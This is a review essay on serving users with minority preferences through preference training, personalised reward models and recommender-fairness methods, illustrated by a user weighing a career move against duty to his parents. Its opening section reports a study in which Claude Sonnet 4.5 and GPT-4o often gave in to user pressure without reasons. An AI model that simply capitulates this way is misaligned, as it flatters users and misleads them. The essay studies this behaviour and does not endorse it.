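Three coders from outside the research team gave each reply three marks. The first two are each 1 or 0, for whether the reply acknowledges the limits of the view it expresses and whether it points out the conflict with other views or with the evidence. The third is 1 if the model holds firm with reasons or changes its position for good reasons, 0.5 for a mixed case, and 0 if it simply gives in. The researchers multiplied the three marks, so a zero on any of them makes the reply's score zero, and averaged the scores over all the replies to pressure.

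| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position for good reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes that simply gave in | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and call the result illustrative. Coders had to label a change as capitulation whenever its basis was unclear, which makes the reported capitulation rates more likely to be too high, although the researchers describe them as lower bounds. The prompts varied in whether the user's claim was correct, contested or wrong, but not in how many people share it, so we can't tell from this study whether atypical users meet more sycophancy than others or like it more.

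Both models scored lowest on interpersonal and professional questions, and Daniel's question is both. Some of what counts as giving in on such questions may serve the user well. If Daniel repeats that his parents come first, he is the authority on that, and an assistant that keeps arguing for the move serves him worse. A user's insistence is not evidence on a factual question, such as whether a cryptocurrency is safe. How well the assistant serves Daniel then depends on whether it works out how he might support his parents and still have a career, or just drops its objections and tells him that he is right.

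## Which corrections from recommender systems carry over to training?

Recommender researchers have developed many ways to serve unusual users better. How much each could help an assistant depends mainly on whether the assistant can tell its users apart. Suppose that 80% of the people who ask Daniel's question want answer A and 20% want answer B, and that nothing in the conversation shows which one a given person wants. The assistant can then only choose how often to give each answer.

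| What the assistant writes | People who want A and get it | People who want B and get it | Everyone who gets what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| A and B in the proportions 80:20 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| A and B equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whichever the person wants | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, any change that helps people like Daniel hurts people like Karin, who outnumber them four to one. Correcting a single shared standard can only move an assistant between those rows, unless some third answer suits both groups. The assistant needs information about the user to reach the last row.

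### Giving rare preferences more weight

The simplest correction multiplies the training loss on niche users' data by a weight above 1. When Pan and colleagues tested this on the recommender MultVAE across three datasets, accuracy rose by 2% to 4% for the least mainstream fifth of users and fell by 0.3% to 4% for the most mainstream fifth.

Developers could apply a similar correction to an assistant by giving extra weight to comparisons from raters with low support rates, but they would need to know which comparisons came from the same rater. In a pooled reward model, the weight only changes how many votes each comparison counts as. If raters split 80:20 and each choice of B counts $w$ times, B's share becomes $0.2w/(0.8 + 0.2w)$. The table assumes a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often.

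| Weight on choices of B | B's weighted share | Trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.0001% of the time |
| 1.3 | 25% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 90% |

A modest weight does almost nothing for Daniel, and a large one hands the question to him at Karin's expense.

Reweighting makes more sense when the reward model takes the user as an input, because the model can then learn Daniel's preferences without losing Karin's. Zhao and colleagues added weights of 1.1 to 1.3 to P-RLHF, the best of the three personalised methods they tested. On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.3% for minority users and from 89.3% to 90.1% for the majority. The minority's gain is nine of 300 test choices, so it could be due to chance. On DSP, accuracy rose 3 points for the minority and fell 2 points for the majority. Because the majority made up 85% of users, overall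 accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%.

Reweighting carries over to training, with gains about as modest as in recommender systems. Unless developers first use repeated questions to identify careless raters, it also gives those raters more influence, because they have low support rates just as raters with atypical values do.

### Correcting for missing people and missing answers

Ratings on a film site are not a random sample of opinions. Suppose 100 people have seen a film, and half would give it five stars and half one star, so the true average is 3. If 40% of the first group rate the film but only 10% of the second group do, the site receives 20 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, which average 4.2. Inverse propensity scoring weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the site would receive it. Each five-star rating then counts as 2.5 people and each one-star rating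 as 10, which gives 50 of each and restores the average of 3.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues list propensity scores among the main remedies for selection and exposure bias. A developer wants a low average error over all pairs of users and items, but ordinary training minimises the error over the recorded pairs. The weighted version is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{|U|\,|I|} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{recorded}} \frac{\delta\big(f(u,i),\, r_{ui}\big)}{p_{ui}}$$

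where $|U|$ and $|I|$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta$ measures the error of the prediction $f(u,i)$ against the rating $r_{ui}$, and $p_{ui}$ is the probability that the rating was recorded. On average this equals the error over all pairs, provided the probabilities are correct and none is zero.

One of the two probabilities that matter for an assistant is the chance that a given kind of answer appeared in a comparison. Developers can know or estimate this chance because they choose which models write the answers and how to pair them. They could then weight the comparisons to undo some of the effect that Shirali and colleagues described, in which the mix of answers in the data changes which one ranks first. But if only 1% of pairs contain a certain kind of answer, each of those pairs has to count about a hundred times, which also magnifies any rater's mistake in them. If no pair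 contains that kind of answer, there is nothing to weight. Asking the model for more varied answers before raters see them is a better solution to both problems.

The other probability is the chance that a person became a rater, and developers usually cannot know it. If 30% of users but only 5% of raters share Daniel's preference, each rater who shares it should get a weight of 6 and every other rater a weight of 0.74. To calculate these weights, the developer must already know that 30% of users share the preference. Population statistics on age and country are easy to find, but they help only to the extent that values correlate with age and country. Ratings from an assistant's own users have the same problem, because logs don't record the opinions of people who never rate. Chen and colleagues describe a recommender study that avoided this problem by asking people to rate randomly selected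 items. A developer could similarly ask a random sample of users to compare answers.

Even a perfect correction would leave A ahead by 70 to 30. With the same KL weight and reference model as before, the assistant would still write A 99.98% of the time. Propensity scoring can fix a miscount of how many people want B, but it doesn't protect people who really are in the minority.

### Training for the worst-served group

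Instead of fixing the weights in advance, developers can keep moving them towards whoever is doing worst. Pan and colleagues began with a rule of this kind for recommenders. It chooses a weight $w_u$ for each user's loss $L_u$ by solving

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_u w_u L_u - c\,\|w\|^2$$

where no weight can be negative and the weights must add up to the number of users. With $c = 0$, all the weight goes to the single user with the largest loss. With a very large $c$, everyone counts equally.

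This rule did not help when applied to raw losses. Niche users tend to have larger losses even when the model can learn little more about them, so a large loss is a poor sign that more training would help. Pan and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its average drop over recent rounds of training. On MovieLens, overall accuracy (NDCG) was 0.3401 without adaptive weights, 0.3396 with weights from raw losses and 0.3456 with weights from the drop in loss.

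MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose alongside their impossibility result, applies the worst-group idea to assistants. It first sorts raters into groups, each with its own reward model. The procedure assigns every rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to its raters, and repeats. Training then looks for the assistant that maximises

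$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, one training method finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the assistant to raise that group's reward. Group robust preference optimisation, a related method that Zhao and colleagues cite, has a similar aim but doesn't use a separate reward model.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 simulated raters from pairs of groups that wanted different kinds of answers. The sorting procedure assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. In the ten-to-one row, the second group is the smaller one.

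| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The small group's results in the ten-to-one row are below 50%, so training made the answers worse by that group's own standards. This is a rare sign of absolute loss. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but the small group also fell below 50% in five of the six runs with ratios of two to one and six to one.

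The case for MaxMin-RLHF itself is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of raters for its reward models, so the fair comparison is with the first row. MaxMin-RLHF was ahead for all six groups, but by 8 points at most and usually by less than 3. It did better in their film-review experiment, where it suited both groups by producing text that was both positive and short.

When A and B really conflict and the assistant can't tell who is asking, the worst-off group does best if the assistant gives each answer half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups. If only 1% of people wanted B, switching from always answering A to an even mix would cut the share of people who get the answer they want from 99% to 50%.

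Rewards also can't be compared directly between groups. Adding 10 to every score from the reward model for Karin's group changes none of its predictions, but it would make her group look so well served that training would optimize only for Daniel's. Developers would have to make the scores comparable, for example by measuring each group's gain in reward over the reference model.

### Keeping the population's proportions

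A calibrated recommender is designed to reproduce a user's own mix of tastes. If a fifth of the films someone watches are documentaries, about two of ten recommendations should be documentaries. An assistant usually gives one answer at a time, so the nearest counterpart is to vary its answers across conversations in proportion to the preferences in the population.

Slocum and colleagues do this by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One part keeps the trained model's answers varied, and the other keeps them close to what the reference model would write. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the parts separate weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With two answers, the optimal assistant is

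$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives the standard method. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 turns odds of a million to one back into four to one. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the reference model's own leaning also has less influence. A reference model that writes A 99% of the time would lead to an assistant that writes it 86% of the time, compared with 99.7% when both weights are 1.

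In experiments with Mistral-7B, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than sampling more randomly from a DPO model. Quality still fell as variety rose, and Slocum and colleagues got their best results well short of full proportionality. Variety also helped on hard maths problems when the model had many attempts, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

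Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty. Their preference-matching method maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)]$, which has the solution $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$. This solution reproduces the preference proportions implied by the reward model, regardless of the reference model's output probabilities. Because most strings of words are nonsense, they had to restrict the method to answers that resemble natural language.

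This version brought the assistant closer to the reward model's preferences, as the earlier divergence figures show, but it had side effects. In the Llama run with the KL weight at 1, the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 (lower is better). Entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. So matching the proportions between pairs of answers didn't make the answers more varied overall.

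Both methods can technically be applied to training, but they fix a different problem from Daniel's. They move the assistant from the first row of the opening table to the second, so its answers reflect people's opinions more accurately. This helps users who ask what others think or want several ideas to choose from. But Daniel wants advice about his parents, and he would have to ask five times, on average, to see B once.

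### Removing the part of the score that everyone shares

In the product-recommendation experiment described earlier, subtracting each item's average score restored variety. But the average scores of an assistant's answers also reflect accuracy and safety, because nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a dangerous one. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine and another gives the wrong dose. Karin's rewards for them are 9 and 1, and Daniel's are 8 and 2, so the averages are 8.5 and 1.5. Subtracting these averages leaves Daniel with −0.5 for the correct dose and +0.5 for the wrong one, so training would teach the assistant to give him the wrong dose.

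Developers could shrink the shared part instead of removing it. In this example, keeping more than a seventh of it ranks the correct dose first for Daniel. They could also change it only on questions where the disagreement is about values. Either way, they would need a reward model that predicts Daniel's preferences well and separate checks for accuracy and safety.

Pushing every user away from popular items can fail even in recommenders. Schirmer and colleagues used activation steering, which researchers had already applied to language models. It adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations as it runs, without retraining it. To find the direction, they fed a recommender artificial histories, some made up of popular items and others of obscure ones, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

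Their method, SPREE, then adjusts the strength and sign of the steering for each user. A small regression model estimates from the activations whether a user's recommendations are too popular or too obscure for that person, and SPREE steers away from popular items or towards them accordingly. Across four datasets, it reduced the mismatch between the popularity of users' recommendations and that of their past choices by 4% to 16%. Steering everyone away from popular items increased the mismatch by 143% on one dataset and 106% on another. On three of the four datasets, including the one with the 106% increase, the recommender was already suggesting items that were too obscure for the average user before any steering.

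The lesson about adjusting for each person probably carries over better than the method. A direction from common answers to uncommon ones would not lead specifically to B. Daniel wants advice that takes duty to parents seriously, and an answer that is uncommon in some other way would not help him. Developers would need a direction for each relevant value, such as the scale from traditional to secular values, and an estimate of where Daniel stands on it. Schirmer and colleagues tested SPREE only on recommenders.

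### Separate models, and one model that learns from them

If data from dissimilar people make predictions for niche users worse, one remedy is to keep some of the data apart. Local fine-tuning trains one recommender on everyone's data, then adapts a copy for each user with data selected for that user. TALL, a mixture of experts built by Pan and colleagues, trains 100 models together and combines their predictions differently for each user. The table gives accuracy (NDCG) for the least and most mainstream fifths of users.

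| Method | MovieLens: least / most | Yelp: least / most | CDs and vinyl: least / most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | .2354 / .4546 | .0686 / .1355 | .1100 / .1596 |
| Local fine-tuning | .2707 / .4657 | .0740 / .1432 | .1343 / .1770 |
| TALL | .2746 / .4734 | .0772 / .1505 | .1392 / .2013 |

Local fine-tuning and TALL improved accuracy for all five groups on every dataset, and by much more than reweighting did. But local fine-tuning needed 6,040 separate models for MovieLens.

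TALL's success depended on how it combined the experts. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a small network learns how much weight to give each expert for each user. On MovieLens, this helped the least mainstream fifth of users but made results worse for the middle three fifths, probably because the network learned mostly from mainstream users. TALL instead gives more weight to the experts that best predict a sample of the user's own choices held out of the experts' training, and this helped every group. Some of TALL's lead over the uncorrected model may come from this extra use of data, and the method can't work for someone who has made no choices yet.

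PAFO, Zhao and colleagues' proposed remedy, applies the same idea to reward models but ends with a single model. They first train a personalised reward model on everyone's data, then continue training a copy on each minority group's data to produce specialists. The final model starts as a copy of one minority specialist and learns from all the comparisons. For each comparison, it also learns to imitate the specialist for that user's group, including how strongly the specialist favours one answer. After training, the final model doesn't need group labels, but it still needs the user's identity and some of their past choices.

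Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised accuracy for minority users by about 5 points on both Personal-LLM and DSP, and for majority users by 1.8 points on Personal-LLM and 0.3 points on DSP. The specialists had done much better for the minority, and PAFO's single model captured only about a third of their gain. On Personal-LLM, PAFO beat simple reweighting by five test choices out of 300. The evidence for its advantage is stronger on DSP, where it beat reweighting by about 2 points for both groups. All these users were simulated, and Zhao and colleagues did not use the reward models to train an assistant.

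Training separate reward models can help even when the groups are the same size. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of three groups of simulated raters, and accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%. They call one group the majority, but each had 20 raters, so the experiment provides evidence about conflicting preferences but little about rare ones.

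Separation can also take place later, when the reward model's scores train the assistant. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward $R$ lies above or below the average for the same prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each reward with the past rewards of the user's preference group $p$ instead:

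$$\tilde{A} = \frac{R - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of those past rewards. If a group's rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a reward of 0.4 scores +1. For a group that averages 0.8 with the same standard deviation, the same reward would score −4.

Wang and colleagues at Apple tested this method, P-GRPO, by having an 8-billion-parameter language model predict which film a person would watch next. They clustered people by profile.

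| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, rewards compared within each cluster's current batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO raised average accuracy but barely narrowed the gap, which is understandable because ordinary GRPO already compares answers written for the same user and prompt. P-GRPO adds a bonus when a whole batch of answers is better than the group usually gets, but it doesn't make the group's data more common. The benefit disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned people to clusters at random. The method could carry over to assistants that receive a user profile, but developers would need meaningful groups during training. The worst-served cluster in this test also may not have been one with rare tastes.

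### Choosing what to aim for

These corrections pursue different goals, which can conflict even over a single answer. Suppose 80% of users are like Karin, who rates A at 8, and the rest are like Daniel, who rates it at 4. The average is 7.2. The assistant could instead write answer C, which gives equal space to the career and to the duty to parents. Karin rates C at 7.5 and Daniel rates it at 7, for an average of 7.4.

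C is better for the average user and much better for the worst-off, but a developer who insists on making nobody worse off would have to reject it, because Karin loses half a point. Zhao and colleagues adopt this standard, which they call Pareto fairness, for PAFO. Under it, a change counts as an improvement only if no group loses and at least one gains. The standard suits a personalised model, which can learn about Daniel without changing what it gives Karin. When users share one answer, it mostly protects the starting point. If the assistant always writes A, the standard rules out any move towards B. It would also have ruled out the preference training that produced this assistant from a reference model that writes both equally often.

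Ordinary preference training roughly aims for the best average result, which leaves Daniel with nothing whenever A and B are the only choices. Aiming for the best result for the worst-off group protects him, but the outcome depends heavily on how developers draw the groups. A very small group with extreme demands would count as much as everyone else together. Someone who wants help building a weapon would always be among the worst served, so developers would first have to decide which preferences the assistant should try to satisfy.

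None of these goals requires a smaller gap between users. TALL made recommendations more accurate for every group, but the accuracy gap between the most and least mainstream fifths of users grew from .067 to .073 on Yelp and from .050 to .062 on CDs and vinyl. This result meets Pan and colleagues' aim, but it fails if the goal is equal accuracy.

For answers that everyone shares, a compromise between these goals seems more sensible than any one of them alone. Developers could look for answers that substantially help the worst-served users while limiting how much anyone else loses. With a limit of one point, C would be acceptable, but always writing B would be ruled out if Karin rated it at 5, however much Daniel liked it.

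## Does learning or asking what each user wants solve the problem?

An assistant that knew Daniel wants answer B and Karin wants answer A could serve both of them. It could learn this from the choices they make between answers, or they could tell it. Learning from choices spares Daniel from explaining himself, but it works best for people who resemble somebody in the training data.

### Collaborative filtering for reward models

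Several research groups have adapted collaborative filtering to reward models by treating a user's score for an answer as a weighted sum of features that all users share:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, f_k(x,y)$$

Each feature $f_k$ measures some quality of the answer, and the weight $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it. Training on many raters' comparisons fits the features and the weights together, so nobody chooses the features in advance, and they may not match any quality people have a word for. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the model learns only the $K$ weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a whole reward model. A film recommender can store a list of numbers for every film, but an assistant can write any text, so a language model has to compute the features from the question and the answer.

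*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds the features as a thin layer on top of an existing reward model and requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes a new user as a blend of existing users who liked some of the same answers. It gives more weight to existing users if the model's predictions for them match the new user's choices. Suppose the new user has made eight choices, and the model predicts that Ana would make each one with 80% probability and Tomas with 50%. In the simplest version of the formula, Ana counts $(0.8/0.5)^8 \approx 43$ times as much as Tomas, so the new user's description is almost a copy of Ana's.

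The table shows how accurately each method predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data.

| Method | New users | Comparisons from each | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 643 real people (PRISM) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| LoRe | 20 real annotators (TL;DR) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| LoRe | 1,000 simulated (Personal-LLM) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| CoPL | 100 simulated, two groups | 8 | 62.8% | 63.9% |
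| CoPL | 100 simulated, four groups | 16 | 55.7% | 61.6% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive because the users are real and four comparisons are very few. LoRe's accuracy rose as new users supplied more comparisons, so learning personal weights did help. But some of the ten-point gain could come from differences in training that would help even if everyone had the same weights. Testing LoRe with the average weights for every new user would show how much of the gain comes from those differences.

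The other results are less convincing. On TL;DR, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when both models trained on 150 comparisons per existing user instead of 100. Much of the lead therefore came from the pooled model's shortage of data. The simulated users in Personal-LLM are weighted sums of reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes and real people's preferences may not have. CoPL was nearly as accurate as separate models trained with full knowledge of the groups, but the groups were the same size, so none of its users was atypical.

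### More raters or more comparisons?

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. The paper tests this method on 500 new simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn useful features itself. With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance. With 30 comparisons the model adapted well, and further comparisons added little.

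Developers can't simply add personal weights to an existing reward model. When Barreto and colleagues trained a pooled model first and then learned personal weights on its internal features, the personalized model did no better than the pooled model alone. The features became useful only when the training data identified which comparisons came from the same rater.

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how well a model's average loss on its raters reflects its loss on the whole population. For any one model, with $m$ raters who each make $n$ comparisons, the two differ by at most

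$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right]$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $g = \ln(2/\delta)$. $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Extra comparisons per rater shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. However many comparisons each rater makes, the limit never falls to zero unless the number of raters grows too.

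With $V_{\text{within}} = 0.1$, $V_{\text{between}} = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 100 raters making 1,000 comparisons each give a limit of 0.053, while the same total number of comparisons spread over 10,000 raters gives 0.005. The formula concerns the average user, but the advice matters even more for atypical users. If one person in a hundred holds an outlook, a pool of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it.

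### A quality that no feature measures

Suppose a reward model has learned two features, practical detail and warmth, but Daniel cares about a third, how much weight an answer gives to his duty to his parents.

| Answer | Practical detail | Warmth | Duty to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A and B get the same score, $7w_1 + 5w_2$, whatever Daniel's weights are, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, although he would almost always choose B.

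The model can also learn the wrong thing about him. If he happened to choose the warmer answers in his first few comparisons, the model will put all his weight on warmth and predict that he prefers C to D. More comparisons would show that warmth doesn't explain his choices, but the model still couldn't predict them well. LoRe can't set all his weights to zero and treat every comparison as a toss-up, because the weights must add up to one. It also can't represent someone who dislikes warmth unless another feature happens to measure coldness. Allowing negative weights would solve that problem. Similarly, CoPL can't describe Daniel as a blend of existing users if none of them cares about duty.

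Adding the missing feature would do little to improve average accuracy, which is what training rewards. Suppose a duty feature would raise accuracy from 50% to 90% for the 1% of users who care about duty, while a better measure of detail would raise everyone's accuracy by 2 points. The duty feature would raise average accuracy by only 0.4 points, so if the model has room for just one more feature, training will add the measure of detail. This may help explain why personalised models still predict atypical users' preferences less well.

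More features would help. In simulations by Barreto and colleagues, a model with at least 32 features lost almost no accuracy as users' tastes became more varied. But extra features are useful only if some raters' choices reveal the quality in question. Barreto and colleagues also ran a harder test, using existing reward models as the users and leaving each one out of training in turn. With 50 comparisons, the personalised model matched or beat the pooled one for most of the left-out users, but not all.

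Matching a newcomer to an existing user has the same weakness. When Dong and colleagues gave new users the reward model of the most similar existing user, that model did only slightly better than the pooled one. Their dataset had just eight users, so a close match was unlikely. After seeing only 30 to 300 of a new user's comparisons, GPO came much closer to the accuracy of a model trained on 100,000 of them.

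### Telling the model what to look for

Daniel can avoid the missing-feature problem by saying he wants advice that starts from his duty to his parents. The model then only has to interpret his request correctly, whether or not any rater shares his view.

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on comparisons that users of the LMArena website had made on creative and everyday questions. The best model predicted 68.7% of the users' choices. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model that also reads a list of criteria, and it picked the right answer about 97% of the time.

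The two figures measure different abilities because GPT-4o, not a user, wrote these criteria. It read both answers and wrote hypothetical reasons for preferring each. The 97% therefore shows that a model can recognise which of two answers fits a description written with both answers in view. A real user has to say what they want before seeing any answers, and usually says it less precisely.

The experiment also found that ordinary language models were less accurate at following criteria that favoured an unpopular answer. On one test set, GPT-4.1 was right 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the answer the original user had chosen, but only 89.3% when they favoured the rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.1% and 83.3%. Jia and colleagues conclude that such models have learned majority preferences and tend to revert to them. Some rejected answers may have been worse, which would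 make it harder to write a convincing reason for choosing them. Still, the trained model showed almost no gap, so the criteria contained enough information to identify the answer they favoured.

When the researchers replaced some of the criteria that favoured the rejected answer with criteria that favoured the other answer, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 72.1%, compared with 93.5% for the trained model. These mixed criteria are closer to Daniel's position, since he also wants a good career and would like some of what answer A offers.

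*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover those points and another to avoid them. Without information about the user, the best reward model chose the answer written to cover the points 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the user's actual list, accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%.

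That model was also Gemini 3 Flash, so it was judging its own answers, half of which were designed not to meet the user's needs. Five human annotators checked the pairs. They rated how well each answer met the user's needs on a five-point scale, giving the satisfying answers 4.8 to 4.9 and the others about 1.5. They also rated the satisfying answers slightly more helpful in general, which may partly explain why models did better than chance without information about the user.

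### Custom instructions and memory

Many assistants let users write standing instructions, and some keep notes from earlier conversations. The model can learn what a user values from either, but neither usually includes a list of criteria for the question at hand. An instruction such as "family comes first" doesn't specify how to weigh a job abroad against a parent's need for care. In both benchmarks, the criteria had already been worked out.

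Ma and colleagues found that adding ten of the user's relevant past questions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate than adding none. They then trained another model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria. Using this list recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on it, but accuracy remained far below what the models achieved with the true list. This suggests that for an assistant with memory, storing more about Daniel matters less than working out which parts of his history bear on his question.

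Tests in which people judged the answers have had mixed results. In the study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives approved of GPT 5.4's answers much more when it wrote for their side. In the memory experiment described earlier, people liked answers that drew on notes about them slightly less than answers that didn't. Neither experiment tested a standing instruction about someone's values, which is what Daniel would use, across their everyday questions.

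### What personalisation costs

Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned a copy for each user, and tested the copies on the benchmark RewardBench. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". The large losses came from the two datasets of simulated users. Performance barely changed for the five real annotators in TL;DR, who mostly agreed with one another.

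The simulated users in one of these datasets differed only in the expertise, detail and style they wanted, so they had not asked for less safe answers. More likely, fine-tuning on a narrow set of choices made the model worse at judging everything else. Learning only a few weights on fixed features should do less damage, although a user's weights could still give safety too little influence. Dong and colleagues tested reward models, not assistants, so the 20% indicates a risk of one method but doesn't estimate what Daniel would lose.

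Privacy is a larger concern for people with unusual values. A profile that would help Daniel has to record something about his religion or his family. Rare traits also make people easier to identify. If one person in ten holds each of three unrelated views, only one in a thousand holds all three. Developers could reduce the risk by learning each user's weights on that user's own device, which the method of Barreto and colleagues allows because the calculation is small.

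Personalisation also takes effort, mostly from users whom the default serves badly. At one minute per comparison, 30 comparisons take half an hour. Karin can skip them and lose little. Writing instructions is quicker, but Barreto and colleagues point out that people often can't fully explain their preferences. Learning from choices doesn't require them to. An assistant could combine the two methods by asking one question when its answer depends on the user's reply. For example, it could ask Daniel whether he sees the move as his own decision or the family's.

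### When a known preference is hard to satisfy

An accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good assistant, because training may fail to find behaviour that scores well. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) argue that users whose rewards are hard to optimise could become a new underserved group. They tested this on two simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. Scripted users wanted different speeds, and in some versions different heights or levels of energy use. Each user had a reward model learned from comparisons.

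Standard training started from the same initial behaviour for every user. Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, trains for easy users first and builds on the results for harder ones. It optimises one user's reward, saves the resulting behaviour, and checks how well every saved behaviour suits every user. It then picks the worst-served user it can still feasibly train for and trains from the best saved starting point. For example, if a user wants a robot to run fast, a robot that has learned to run at medium speed for someone else is a better starting point than the initial behaviour.

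With 12 users and error-free feedback, average satisfaction rose from 0.34 to 0.51 on the runner's speed task and from 0.18 to 0.33 on the hopper task with speed and height. Kim and Choi attribute much of the gain to users whom standard training had served badly. These users were hard to serve because what they wanted was far from the initial behaviour, which does not necessarily make them unusual.

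Something similar could happen with language models, though the experiment doesn't show it. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. If it writes B one time in ten, a batch of 16 answers has an 81% chance of containing at least one B. If it writes B one time in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%, and training will rarely have a B to reward even if the reward model predicts Daniel's preferences perfectly. Asking the model for more varied answers, which worked for raters' comparisons, should also help here.

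### How far should an assistant adapt?

Gârbacea argues that models should learn each user's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone, and that this helps people with minority preferences without making answers worse for anyone else. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation risks creating filter bubbles, locking people into their current values and enabling psychological manipulation, but considers these risks manageable within those limits.

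The case for limiting personalisation is strongest when a preference concerns facts or other people's safety. Suppose Daniel asks whether a herbal supplement will cure his father's heart disease and hopes to hear that it will. His values should shape the advice about care, but they don't affect whether the supplement works. A perfectly personalised answer would satisfy him but would still be bad, as it would be for the user who wants help building a weapon.

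Developers could use shared features to build in such limits. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for safety and factual accuracy. Developers could give these the same large weight for everyone and let users change only the rest. But it is difficult to decide what belongs in the fixed part. Some people would say that encouraging a grown child to give up a career for ageing parents is harmful. If developers let the majority define harm this way, the pooled standard returns as a safety rule, and personalisation can't help Daniel on the question he cares about most. Gârbacea's own argument that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral applies to these limits too. A narrow rule covering false claims and serious harm to others would leave Daniel's decision to him.

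Competition between providers could serve different users without any one assistant having to adapt. Suppose 80% of people want A and 20% want B, each provider offers only one kind of answer, and people choose at random among providers that suit them equally well. If five providers all offer A, each has 20% of the users. A provider that switched to B would attract everyone who wants B and still have 20%, so it has no reason to switch. With six providers, each starts with 16.7%, so one that switched would gain users. If only 1% of people wanted B, there would have to be more than 100 providers before one could gain users by switching.

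This also assumes that people can tell which provider suits them, that switching is easy, and that a specialised assistant costs no more per user to run. The leaderboard study shows that assistants can differ enough for the choice to matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked last of 12 models according to a standard reward model, but first when the criterion was concise answers. But that is a difference of style, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared mostly expressed similar values. Daniel also uses his assistant for spreadsheets and recipes, so he would have little reason to switch to one that gave better advice about his parents if it did everything else worse.
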